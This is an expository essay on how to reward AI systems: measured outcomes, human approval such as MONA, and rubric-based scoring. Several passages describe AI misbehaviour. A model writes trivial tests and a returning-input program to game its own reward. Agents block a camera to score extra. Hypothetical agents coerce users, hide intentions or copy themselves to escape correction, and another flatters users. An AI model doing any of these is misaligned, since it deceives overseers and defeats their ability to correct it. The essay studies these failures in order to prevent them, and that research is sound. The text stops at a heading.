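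The checker can also have bugs. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in the checker. A model whose reward depends on it could learn to exploit one. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, one of which has a formal proof of its own consistency. The standard recheck doesn't use them, but developers can choose a stricter mode that runs them all. A false proof would then have to get past every checker.

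Even a perfect proof checker measures only whether a proof is correct. In August 2026 Alpöge announced another result, about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, with a paper of nearly 100 pages written using Claude. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the paper was "so poorly written" that it caused trouble for readers. A developer who wants proofs that teach mathematicians something needs a training signal in addition to correctness.

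### Who sets the reward in the two-level scheme

Silver and Sutton sketch a two-level scheme for training an AI system. At the lower level, the system learns to maximise a reward made up of environmental signals. At the upper level, the user's satisfaction adjusts which signals count and by how much, so the system isn't left to pursue one fixed measure.

Suppose a user asks for help getting fitter, and the reward is a weighted sum of a step score and a sleep score, each out of ten:

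reward = w₁ × steps + w₂ × sleep

In this invented example, the system starts with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and chooses between two exercise plans:

| Plan | Steps | Sleep | Reward with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Reward with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard training | 9 | 4 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Moderate training | 6 | 8 | 6.4 | 7.2 |

At first the system recommends hard training. The user tries it and reports being exhausted and miserable, so the upper level shifts the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, and the system switches to moderate training. The step and sleep scores for each plan haven't changed, but the user's dissatisfaction led to new weights that reversed the plans' ranking.

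Human judgment therefore still comes first in Silver and Sutton's scheme, though they present it as a move away from human ratings. They describe user feedback as the top-level goal, and in a footnote they suggest that one could view it as the system's single overall objective. The user still decides what counts as success, while the expert who predicts whether a plan will work loses authority. This fits the evidence since Meehl, which gives reasons to doubt experts' predictions but none to take the choice of goal away from the people affected.

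The scheme also inherits the weaknesses of user satisfaction. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update came partly from a reward based on users' reactions. In Silver and Sutton's scheme, a user who enjoys flattery could steer the weights towards it. Their sketch also leaves open whose satisfaction should count when one user's wishes harm someone else.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works on how to make reinforcement learning agents try to do what their designers intend (the alignment problem), agrees with much of Silver and Sutton's forecast. Byrnes expects powerful agents to learn from experience and thinks they will probably need long-term goals, but argues that the two-level scheme would leave them dangerous.

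In the fitness example, a sufficiently capable agent could get a very high reward by forcing the user to exercise under threat of death. Changing the weights on steps, sleep and heart rate would change the details of the coercion without removing the incentive for it. The upper level can only choose among the available reward functions, so it can't help if they all lead to something terrible when an agent pursues them hard enough. Making user feedback the sole objective doesn't solve this either, because the agent could pressure or manipulate the user into giving better feedback.

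Silver and Sutton reply that people can correct a bad reward by trial and error. If a system starts making too many paperclips, its reward function can change in response to signs of human concern before the system uses up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other, and accept that it gives "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

Byrnes agrees that correcting the reward after an agent misbehaves works today. When an agent in a boat-racing game collected points by spinning in circles, its programmers could edit the reward. But an agent that plans well enough will anticipate the correction. It might hide its intentions or copy itself to another computer, and correcting the reward afterwards would be too late.

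Defenders can reply that this argument does not support a return to prejudgement. Byrnes believes nobody has yet found a safe reward function for such agents, and an agent trained on experts' ratings would have a similar incentive to deceive the experts. The argument is also much weaker for a system that only writes proofs for a checker. And Byrnes distinguishes today's language models, which get most of their habits from human writing, from agents that would learn almost everything from reward.

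These replies justify using measured outcomes for limited tasks, but not for the agents Silver and Sutton have in mind, which would act in the world for years. The main attraction of grounded rewards is that a system can discover strategies people fail to appreciate. If users cannot tell why a strategy is good, they may also fail to notice that it is dangerous while they can still stop it. Silver and Sutton hope that the time needed for real-world trials will slow agents down. It might in drug development, but much of what an agent could do on a computer takes seconds.

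### When an outcome can serve as a reward

Even for a system that poses no such danger, a measured outcome makes a good reward only if it arrives in time to train on, developers can attribute it to the system's action, and it matches the aim. Go meets all three conditions. So does proof checking, as long as someone has stated the theorem correctly and the aim is to find out whether it is true.

Many of Silver and Sutton's other examples meet only some of these conditions. They suggest measured carbon dioxide as a reward for a system that works on global warming, but emissions from the whole world affect that measurement, so the effect of any one experiment the system suggested would be too small to detect. Developers of a health assistant could isolate the effect of its advice by giving the advice to a randomly chosen half of users, but they would still have to wait months for some results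 and years for others.

Developers can avoid waiting for a real outcome by simulating it. Silver and Sutton count measurements from a materials simulator as grounded, but a simulated tensile strength is a prediction about a material that nobody has made. It may be far better than an expert's prediction, and developers can check by making some of the materials.

Matching a measured outcome to the aim is hardest where people disagree about what a good result is. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* calls problems without a clear right or wrong answer perhaps the biggest challenge for reinforcement learning. Even for a cake, the right reward depends on what the user wants. Their report after the first slice is an excellent reward if they want a tasty cake, but it could train the system to add more sugar when they want a healthier diet.

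## The case for letting human judgment overrule the measure

Some people also defend "prejudgement", Silver and Sutton's term for having someone rate an action before knowing its results. These defenders agree that it may limit a system to strategies people can appreciate, but they think this limit could be worth accepting once the system can influence how its own results are measured.

### Approving actions before seeing results

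In the 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*, hosted on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines an AI agent, Arthur, overseen by a person, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur would look for moves that Hugh would think are good rather than moves that win, and so would pass over a brilliant move that Hugh would dismiss.

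Christiano argues that such an agent fails more gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur does mediocre work and Hugh soon notices. But an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem from anyone who might correct it.

Hugh's ratings still have to reflect how bad each mistake would be, just as a loss function does for parole predictions. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best option 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh would instead rate a detour at 0.995 when the bridge is sound, because it takes only a little longer, the detour has the higher expected rating and Arthur takes it.

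Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant, made a more practical case in April 2022. It wanted developers to break long tasks into short steps that make sense on their own, and to train systems on people's demonstrations and ratings of those steps. People already trust some work on similar grounds. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

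Ought's first argument is that many important tasks have no timely outcome. A developer cannot wait thirty years to find out whether to reward a forecast about a vaccine's long-term effects. If AI systems can learn only from results, they will improve fastest at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos.

The second argument is that outcome measures encourage gaming, because they can't fully distinguish what is good from what only seems good. If tampering with a sensor is the easiest way to raise a score, a capable enough system will eventually do it. In Ought's example of a business adviser, training on returns favours decisions that look good in hindsight, while training on a well-equipped supervisor's judgement favours decisions that look good in foresight.

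Ought also recognized that its side might lose, because developers can almost always improve any single metric by training a whole system on it at once, and the separate steps then lose their meaning. Computer vision and language processing had both moved to this kind of training. Ought hoped that advanced systems might reject changes that made their parts harder to understand, but a reader of its forum post asked why anyone under pressure to improve the metric would build in such a rule.

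Some methods of process supervision, which is training that scores each step of a system's work, now also use outcomes. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, includes methods that combine step scores with test case results. A model trained this way learns to follow steps that look good and also lead to a high final score, so training can still reward a trick that the step scores miss.

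### How MONA changes the objective

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") to remove that incentive. Training optimizes only the reward for the current step, but part of that reward comes from an overseer who considers what the step will lead to.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation s_i learns to choose the action a_i that maximises

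r(s_i, a_i) + E[ Σ γ^(j−i) × r(s_j, a_j) ], summed over all later steps j

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the expected total of later rewards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a distant reward counts. MONA replaces the second term:

r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

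Suppose an agent must write tests for a program and then write the program. In this invented example, the reward for writing tests consists entirely of approval, the reward for the program is the share of tests it passes, and γ is 1:

| Tests | Overseer's approval | Later reward for the program | Total under ordinary training | Score for the first step under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
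| Trivial | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the next step easy. MONA favours thorough tests, even though the overseer only slightly prefers them and may not know that the agent could exploit trivial ones. The agent still earns a reward for the program at the second step, but that reward no longer affects how it learns to write tests.

A multi-step reward hack requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. But it does have an incentive to control the current approval, so it may still try to mislead the overseer about the action it is proposing.

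MONA can also produce an agent that outperforms an expert. Suppose the approval for each action equals the exact value of taking it and then letting the expert finish the task. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting agent does at least as well as the expert, since it can choose actions that the expert would value highly but wouldn't have chosen. Silver and Sutton's ceiling is therefore somewhat higher than the expert's own performance, if the approvals accurately forecast the value of each action.

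### Why the overseer must not wait for the result

An overseer who watched the second step of the example would see trivial tests followed by a perfect pass rate, and might raise the approval from 0.8 to 1. The later reward would then affect the first step through the overseer's approval, and training would again favor trivial tests. An overseer who plays out the whole task and bases approval on the final reward has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

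MONA is stricter here than Christiano's essay, which lets Hugh use hindsight. Farquhar and colleagues permit almost any amount of effort on the forecast, including whole research projects, as long as it doesn't use the actual outcome of the agent's action. They consider it safest for overseers to approve only actions that would help them finish the task themselves, but this is very restrictive. They expect it will often be better to ask how useful an action would be if the agent continued the task.

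A more powerful forecaster isn't necessarily safer. If the overseer set up a prediction market on the final score, traders might foresee that trivial tests would raise the score. They could profit by bidding up the price without telling the overseer why, and the overseer would then approve trivial tests that nobody wanted.

The overseer can safely see some consequences. In the discussion of their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues recommend showing the overseer of a computer-using agent the immediate effect of each action. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu" when the task is to book a table, but could then approve going back. They expect the resulting agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful.

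### What happened when a model wrote its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues tried a similar two-step task on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model. The model read a programming problem in plain English, wrote ten tests, and then wrote a program. A second copy of the model, kept fixed during training, scored each test on whether its input was valid and its expected answer was correct, but not on whether the tests covered the problem. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length.

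Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the program influenced how the model learned to write tests.

After about 500 training steps, the model under ordinary training was clearly cheating. When a problem asked it to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, checking that the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 came back as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program returned whatever list it received. Later it used an even simpler strategy, repeating one test and returning a constant. The MONA model sorted the list with Python's built-in function.

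Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training achieved the higher measured reward, but MONA's programs did better on high-quality tests not used in training. A developer who looked only at the measured reward would have chosen the method that wrote worse programs.

MONA probably removed a reason to write worse tests rather than teaching the model to write thorough ones, since the approval never rewarded coverage. The model's existing habits may explain why its tests were thorough. The experiment also provides little evidence about people as overseers, because an AI model did all the judging. The judge had an advantage too, because Farquhar and colleagues told the model being trained to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and gave the judge no such instruction. They intend MONA mainly for the opposite case, where the agent is far more capable than its overseer.

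### How good does the approval have to be?

In a simpler experiment, Farquhar and colleagues varied the quality of the approval. In Camera Dropbox, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid, earning 1 point per box and losing 0.01 points per move. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push in the other, and then push in the first. An intended route of 6 moves would earn 0.94 points, while a 20-move version of the trick would earn 1.80.

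Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval by working out the best way to play under the rules they actually wanted, then scoring each position by its value to a player who played that way. With exact approval, MONA agents learned to push in one box, while ordinary training produced agents that blocked the camera. An agent that began by always using the trick also stopped using it under MONA, so the method does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

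Next the researchers added random errors to the approval. When the errors were large, agents trained to consider one move at a time often failed to do the task. Training agents to look several moves ahead helped, and even with noisy approval there was a range of look-ahead distances at which they did the task well without cheating. Agents trained to look further ahead than that cheated again. The researchers could find the safe range because they knew what the trick was and how many moves it took. Developers of a real system might not know either.

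Agents with very noisy approval cheated more than agents with no approval at all. The approval errors in this experiment were random, but a real overseer might consistently overrate the same bad move.

Real overseers can't calculate the value of every position, so they have to base their approval on something less reliable. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried basing approval on two simple models trained on sample games. One estimated the chance that a move would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the chance that it would lead to cheating. The approval was the difference between the two estimates.

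| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1 million |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% | About 1 million |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The first two rows are only limited confirmation of the original contrast, because Heath took them from Google DeepMind's released result files and didn't repeat the training. In the third row, which is new, the agent with learned approval never cheated but usually failed to do anything useful.

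Heath suggests that the main challenge now is to build approval models with enough foresight to train a capable agent. That is plausible, but this agent had about 1/650 as much training as the others, so its failures could come from weak approval, too little training or both. An agent that can barely push a box into a hole is also unlikely to carry out a more complicated trick. Heath acknowledges this and adds that most settings had only a single run. Longer training might make the agent competent, but it might also bring the cheating back.

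### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA agents won't learn excellent strategies that the overseer can't understand. They think AlphaGo's move 37 would have been difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. This limitation would have no benefit in Go, where the reward is exact. But when the reward might be wrong, a high-scoring strategy that the overseer can't understand could be a discovery or a reward hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

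MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacks that take one step. A chatbot that flatters a user, as the GPT-4o update did, can earn approval immediately. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test, which required no planning in the earlier step, though the penalty for long programs removed the benefit of doing so. Developers therefore have to keep steps small enough to judge, and even a small step by a very capable agent might be dangerous.

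MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent won't plan. Farquhar and colleagues take seriously an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo that short-sighted training may still produce agents that reason about the long term. Such an agent might choose a step that commits its future self to a harmful plan. Training might not prevent this, even though it wouldn't specifically reward it.

For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking, and advised better monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who couldn't tolerate even rare, disguised failures and didn't trust the monitor to catch them.

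By April 2026, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* had described agents that call a tool without relying on what it returns, and had listed MONA among the possible remedies. This strengthens the case for trying MONA, but the direct evidence still comes mainly from small, purpose-built tasks. Farquhar and colleagues had tried more realistic tasks, but found it very hard at the time to get any multi-step reinforcement learning working on language models, and most of the team then moved on to other projects.

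### How a follower of Meehl might reply

An overseer's approval is a forecast, and in Meehl's comparisons, forecasts made without a formula usually failed to beat simple rules. A follower of Meehl would therefore ask to see the record of any overseers who judge without one, but on Ought's long-range tasks there may be no record for decades. The lack of outcomes makes it impossible to fit a formula, but it also removes the best evidence for trusting the overseers.

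MONA's defenders can answer that Meehl's comparisons relied on outcomes that the formula couldn't alter. For example, people checked a parole formula against arrest records that the formula didn't produce. In the programming experiment, the agent wrote the tests that measured its success, and the pass rate stopped reflecting quality during training. When an agent has corrupted a result, a mediocre forecast can be a better training signal than an exact record of that result.

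This reply justifies keeping later results out of the reward for earlier steps, but it doesn't show that the approval must come from holistic judgment. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly allow a hand-written formula. A developer could probably also fit a rule to the results of past human projects and freeze it before training begins. The rule wouldn't be updated on the agent's own results, and it would give identical actions the same score. It might still fail if the agent began to act unlike any human programmer. An overseer could notice something the rule couldn't represent, though Meehl's evidence gives little reason to assume they usually would.

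Developers could also check overseers without breaking MONA's rule. They could let a sample of approved and rejected actions play out in a safe environment, have independent reviewers examine the results closely, and compare the reviewers' findings with the overseers' decisions. The results would have to stay out of training. If developers kept replacing the overseer with whoever had approved the highest-scoring actions, outcomes would gradually influence the reward again.

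Ought's example of a good process is closer to the fixed rules Meehl favoured than to an expert's overall impression. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a researcher asks the same questions about every study, such as whether its participants resembled that person and whether it was a randomised trial, and discards any study that fails one. Answering each question may take judgment, but a fixed rule decides which studies count.

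## The case for human ratings combined by a fixed rule

Supporters of the third position want people to judge AI systems one question at a time, the way Ought's researcher judged studies. They think people are good at noticing and rating things but poor at combining many ratings into one verdict, so a fixed rule should combine them.

Hospitals already combine human ratings by a fixed rule when they assess newborn babies. Someone scores the baby 0, 1 or 2 for each of heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour, then adds up the scores. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) gives this total, the Apgar score, as a famous example of a very simple rule that works.

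### Separating the ratings from the verdict

Meehl had pointed out that a mechanical rule can use subjective inputs. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer treated collecting evidence and combining it as two separate choices. His scheme can also include an overall impression as one more number in the formula. Meijer and colleagues illustrate this "mechanical synthesis" with invented job candidates who each have four scores out of five. One candidate leads another by 13.5 points to 13. Adding the employer's overall impressions, 2 and 3.5 out of five, changes the totals to 15.5 and 16.5 and reverses their order. But the strongest candidate, with 17 points, stays first despite an impression of only 2.5. According to Meijer and colleagues, adding the impression generally doesn't change the quality of decisions unless it has a high weight, but it gives decision makers a greater sense of control.

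People can also supply useful ratings of individual features and then fail to use them in their overall judgment. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn in which pathologists examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease. They rated each slide on nine features and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the nine separate ratings did predict survival, though only modestly.

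### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg proposed fitting a formula to a judge's past verdicts. The formula gives each piece of evidence, or cue, the weight the judge usually gives it, and is then used in the judge's place. It may do better than the judge, even though it is never fitted to actual outcomes.

An equation that Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, take from earlier research shows why it can do better. It breaks down the correlation between a judge's verdicts and the outcomes:

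judge's accuracy = G × R_e × R_s + C × √((1 − R_e²)(1 − R_s²))

- R_e is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome.
- G is how closely the judge's usual weighting agrees with that best sum.
- R_s is how consistently the judge applies the usual weighting.
- C is how well the rest of the judge's verdict, which no weighted sum captures, tracks the rest of the outcome.

The model of the judge applies the judge's usual weighting every time, so its accuracy is G × R_e. If R_e is 0.5, G is 0.8, R_s is 0.75 and C is zero, the judge's accuracy is 0.30 and the model's is 0.40. To match the model, the judge would need a C of about 0.17, which would require some insight that the weighted sum misses. Dawes and colleagues report that studies consistently found the part of judgment outside the weighted sum to be unrelated to accuracy.

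A reward model in RLHF is similar to Goldberg's formula but more complicated. It can remove some of the raters' inconsistency, but it also learns any mistake they make consistently.

### How much the weights matter

In 1974, Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan chose a formula's weights at random, requiring only that each have the right sign, so that a higher score on a good quality always counted in a candidate's favour. Yu and Kuncel report that these random formulas matched or beat human judges on average across five prediction problems. Dawes later called such formulas "improper" linear models, because nobody had fitted their weights to outcomes. The simplest kind gives every quality the same weight.

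Rough weights work when the cues tend to rise and fall together. Suppose two people score the same things on two criteria. One counts the first criterion double and the other counts the second double. If the criteria vary equally and have a correlation of ρ, the correlation between the two totals is:

(4 + 5ρ) / (5 + 4ρ)

When the correlation between the criteria (ρ) is 0.5, the totals correlate at 0.93, so the choice of weights hardly matters. The correlation between the totals drops to 0.80 when the criteria are unrelated and to 0.50 when ρ is −0.5. Candidates who communicate well may often lead well too, but a chatbot's most thorough answer is seldom its shortest. Developers who score both thoroughness and brevity therefore can't rely on Dawes's result to conclude that their choice of weights is unimportant.

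Equal weights can also make a combined prediction less accurate than its best cue alone. Meijer and colleagues warn about this when one cue is strong, the others are weak, and all of them correlate with each other. If a test correlates at 0.5 with job performance, an interview at 0.1, and the two at 0.5 with each other, their equally weighted sum correlates with performance at only 0.35, so the test alone predicts better.

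Inconsistency can do more damage than poor weights. In this invented example, the best measure of an answer's quality is twice its accuracy score plus its clarity score. The judge's weights average exactly 2 and 1, but they change from answer to answer:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | True quality | Equal weights | Judge's weights | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 22 | 13 | 1 and 2 | 17 |
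| B | 7 | 7 | 21 | 14 | 3 and 0 | 21 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 18 | 10 | 3 and 0 | 24 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 13 | 9 | 1 and 2 | 14 |

With equal weights, B scores higher than A, so one of the six pairs is in the wrong order. The judge gets three pairs wrong and picks C, the third-best answer, as the best. But if the judge's weights had varied less, with 2.1 and 0.9 for some answers and 1.9 and 1.1 for others, the judge would have ranked all four answers correctly. The argument for a rule therefore depends on how inconsistent real experts are.

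### Random weights against real experts

Yu and Kuncel tested this on 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and motivation, and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel replaced the overall rating with a formula that combined the seven ratings using weights drawn at random between 0 and 0.5. They repeated this 10,000 times for each group of candidates. They also imitated a completely inconsistent judge by drawing new weights for every candidate. The figures below are correlations with supervisors' ratings of job performance.

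| | Company A | Company B, 1980–88 | Company B, 1989–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 231 | 195 | 421 |
| Best possible weights for these candidates | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Random weights, the same for everyone (average) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Experts' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Random weights, new for each candidate (average) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

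Random weights that stayed the same for every candidate beat the experts in 77% of the draws at Company A, though the difference there was tiny, and in every draw at Company B. The experts at Company B did about as well as a formula whose weights changed for each candidate.

Yu and Kuncel conclude that the experts combined their ratings inconsistently. Odd but consistent weights are unlikely to explain the result at Company B, since none of the random sets of fixed weights did as badly as the experts. But the experts may also have known things about the candidates that weren't in the seven ratings, and irrelevant details could have misled them. In either case, their separate ratings were more useful than their overall judgments. Kuncel's earlier meta-analysis found a similar advantage for formulas in predicting job performance.

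Yu and Kuncel want to keep experts in hiring. One of their suggestions is to let experts choose the weights and have a computer apply them to every candidate.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

AI developers do something similar with rubrics. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used them to train a small language model on medical and scientific questions. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood. In the reference answer, a standard formula gives a full dose of 780 milliequivalents, but the recommended starting dose is about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause complications.

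In the version of their method that uses a fixed rule, training works like this:

1. A stronger language model reads the reference answer and writes a rubric for that question.
2. It labels each criterion, and each label has a weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.
3. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
4. Another model, acting as judge, decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
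5. A rule divides the total weight of the criteria that the answer meets by the total weight of all the criteria. The result is a reward between 0 and 1.
6. An update makes the answers that scored better than the rest of their group more likely.

The rubric for the bicarbonate question has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. Suppose an answer applies the formula, uses the patient's data and interprets his test result correctly, but recommends the full dose at once, which is dangerous. It meets criteria worth 2.0 and gets a reward of 0.38. An answer that recommends only the right starting dose meets one essential criterion and gets 0.19, half as much.

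*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this weakness of weighted sums, in which meeting easy criteria makes up for missing a critical one. One remedy is a gate, such as the rule in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), which reduces the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. Under this rule, the dangerous bicarbonate answer would get zero. The short safe answer would also get zero because the rubric makes showing the formula essential, so whoever chooses the essential criteria is deciding what counts as a good answer.

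### Did the criteria help, or the rule?

Gunjal and colleagues tested their medical model on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop the benchmark. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* that the physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, and a language model checks answers against them.

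Gunjal and colleagues trained models on HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others. When the training reward was a judge's overall mark out of ten, the model scored 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%. Giving the judge a rubric raised it to 34.8% when physicians wrote the rubric and 35.9% when a language model wrote it from a reference answer. HealthBench itself scores answers with rubrics, which may favour models trained with them, but Gunjal and colleagues also found smaller gains on multiple-choice science questions.

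These rubric results support only part of the third position, because they favour writing the criteria down but not having a fixed rule add them up. Gunjal and colleagues found that a judge who read the rubric and gave a single overall mark worked better overall than the weighted sum, which they call brittle. The weighted sum may have suffered from its hand-picked weights, or from allowing only yes-or-no decisions on each criterion. The judge was a language model, so the result doesn't show that a person with the same rubric would do better than the sum.

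Dawes's point about weights held up better. The model that Gunjal and colleagues trained without importance labels scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the one trained with them. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined the same judgments on the same criteria in four ways. Accuracy in choosing between two answers ranged from 72.2% to 73.2% with one judge model and from 71.3% to 73.3% with another.

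Criteria with equal weights may still affect the reward unequally. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 when an answer meets the first criterion and 0.1 when it doesn't, but 0.6 and 0.4 for the second. Meeting the first criterion then adds four times as much to the reward as meeting the second. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) identifies this problem even in judges that correctly separate the answers that meet each criterion from those that don't. Personnel psychologists deal with a similar problem by putting scores on the same scale before adding them.

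The quality of the criteria seems to matter more than their weights. Chen and colleagues report that replacing rubrics written by language models with human-written ones made AI judges an average of 27% more accurate on a set of difficult comparisons. They also report that carelessly generated rubrics reduced one model's accuracy on another benchmark from 55.6% to 42.9%, so a bad rubric can be worse than none. Gunjal and colleagues' model-written rubrics probably did well because the reference answers supplied the expertise.

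Einhorn's pathologists and Yu and Kuncel's psychologists rated every case themselves, but in rubric training, people at most write the criteria, and a model does the rating. A fixed rule can't recover information that the model fails to notice. To test how well models rate, Qian and colleagues edited good answers so that each broke exactly one criterion. When two judge models checked the criteria one at a time, they identified the broken criterion without raising any false alarms in only 27% and 34% of cases.

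### Maintainers write down their standards

Software maintainers have tried to put their judgment into rubrics. METR had found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written patches that passed a benchmark's tests. In June 2026 the AI company Cognition introduced FrontierCode, a benchmark meant to measure whether maintainers would accept a patch. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) say in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each.

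For every task, the maintainer lists the criteria for a good patch and divides them into blockers and non-blockers. A blocker is a criterion the patch must meet for the maintainer to accept it. Non-blockers cover qualities such as readability and have different weights. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

Programs check whatever they can. They run the maintainer's tests, make sure the patch doesn't change too many files, and confirm that the AI's own tests fail on the original faulty code. A language model judges qualities such as style.

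One task asks for a new function that prints all of a program's warnings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The user would see the same text either way, so an ordinary test of the program's output would have passed the patch. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch failed.

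Each task's author looks for gaps in the rubric by playing a lazy or dishonest programmer and trying to get a passing score with a bad patch. To check that the rubric isn't too rigid, the author also writes a good patch that differs from the expected one. The author then writes four more patches that should earn a range of scores, and other reviewers examine the task.

In June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Those figures are out of date as a guide to what AI can do, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard now uses version 2.0. Lu and colleagues say maintainers would accept any patch that meets their criteria. A good check would be to show passing patches to maintainers who don't know the scores, as METR did, and count how many they would accept.

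### When the whole differs from the parts

Critics of rubrics object that an expert's overall view may contain something that no list of criteria captures. Chen and colleagues report that on JudgmentBench, a benchmark of legal work, rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with the true ranking of the answers by quality, while choosing the better of two whole answers gave 0.91. This is strong evidence against relying on rubrics for such work. The result doesn't isolate the effect of the criteria, though, because the second method also let the judge see two answers side by side.

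In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts read reports that AI research tools had written, mostly about computer science. They scored each report for relevance, coverage and two aspects of its citations, then ranked three reports at a time by overall preference. The scores matched the rankings unevenly. One expert's rankings followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another's depended much more on whether citations supported the report's claims.

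Missing criteria explain some of this. Hwang and colleagues had also asked about qualities outside the four criteria, such as organisation and flow, and these influenced the experts' preferences to different degrees. The experts also seem to have had different ideas of what makes a good report. But the results don't show that any of them was inconsistent. An expert who always cares most about citations is perfectly consistent and will still disagree with an equally weighted average. (Each expert also compared at most 30 pairs of reports in this part of the study, so chance could account for some of the unevenness.)

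Researchers could test whether the experts were inconsistent by showing them the same reports again a few months later. If an expert's ranking changed but the separate scores didn't, a fixed rule would probably be more reliable than the expert's verdict. If the ranking stayed the same and still didn't match the scores, the rubric would need another criterion or different weights. If several experts each kept to a different ranking, they would be disagreeing about the target.

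Adding criteria to a rubric leaves some holistic judgment in place, but it makes each judgment smaller and easier for someone else to check. Dawes and colleagues point out that it isn't always clear where rating a feature ends and combining evidence begins. For example, a maintainer who decides whether a patch is readable has to weigh its names, layout and length without a formula.

Developers could also use Sawyer's compromise and include the expert's overall impression as one more item in the rubric. A maintainer who felt that something was wrong with a patch could then lower its score without saying why, but couldn't reject it on that feeling alone.

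## Do human judges add information to a prediction rule?

A maintainer who senses that something is wrong with a patch may have noticed a real fault that the rubric leaves out, or may just dislike the style. If everyone agrees on the outcome that matters, such as the number of bugs, evidence can show which is more common. People who would let judgment overrule the measure expect judges to know things that a rule misses, while followers of Meehl expect judges to overestimate how often they do.

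### The broken leg

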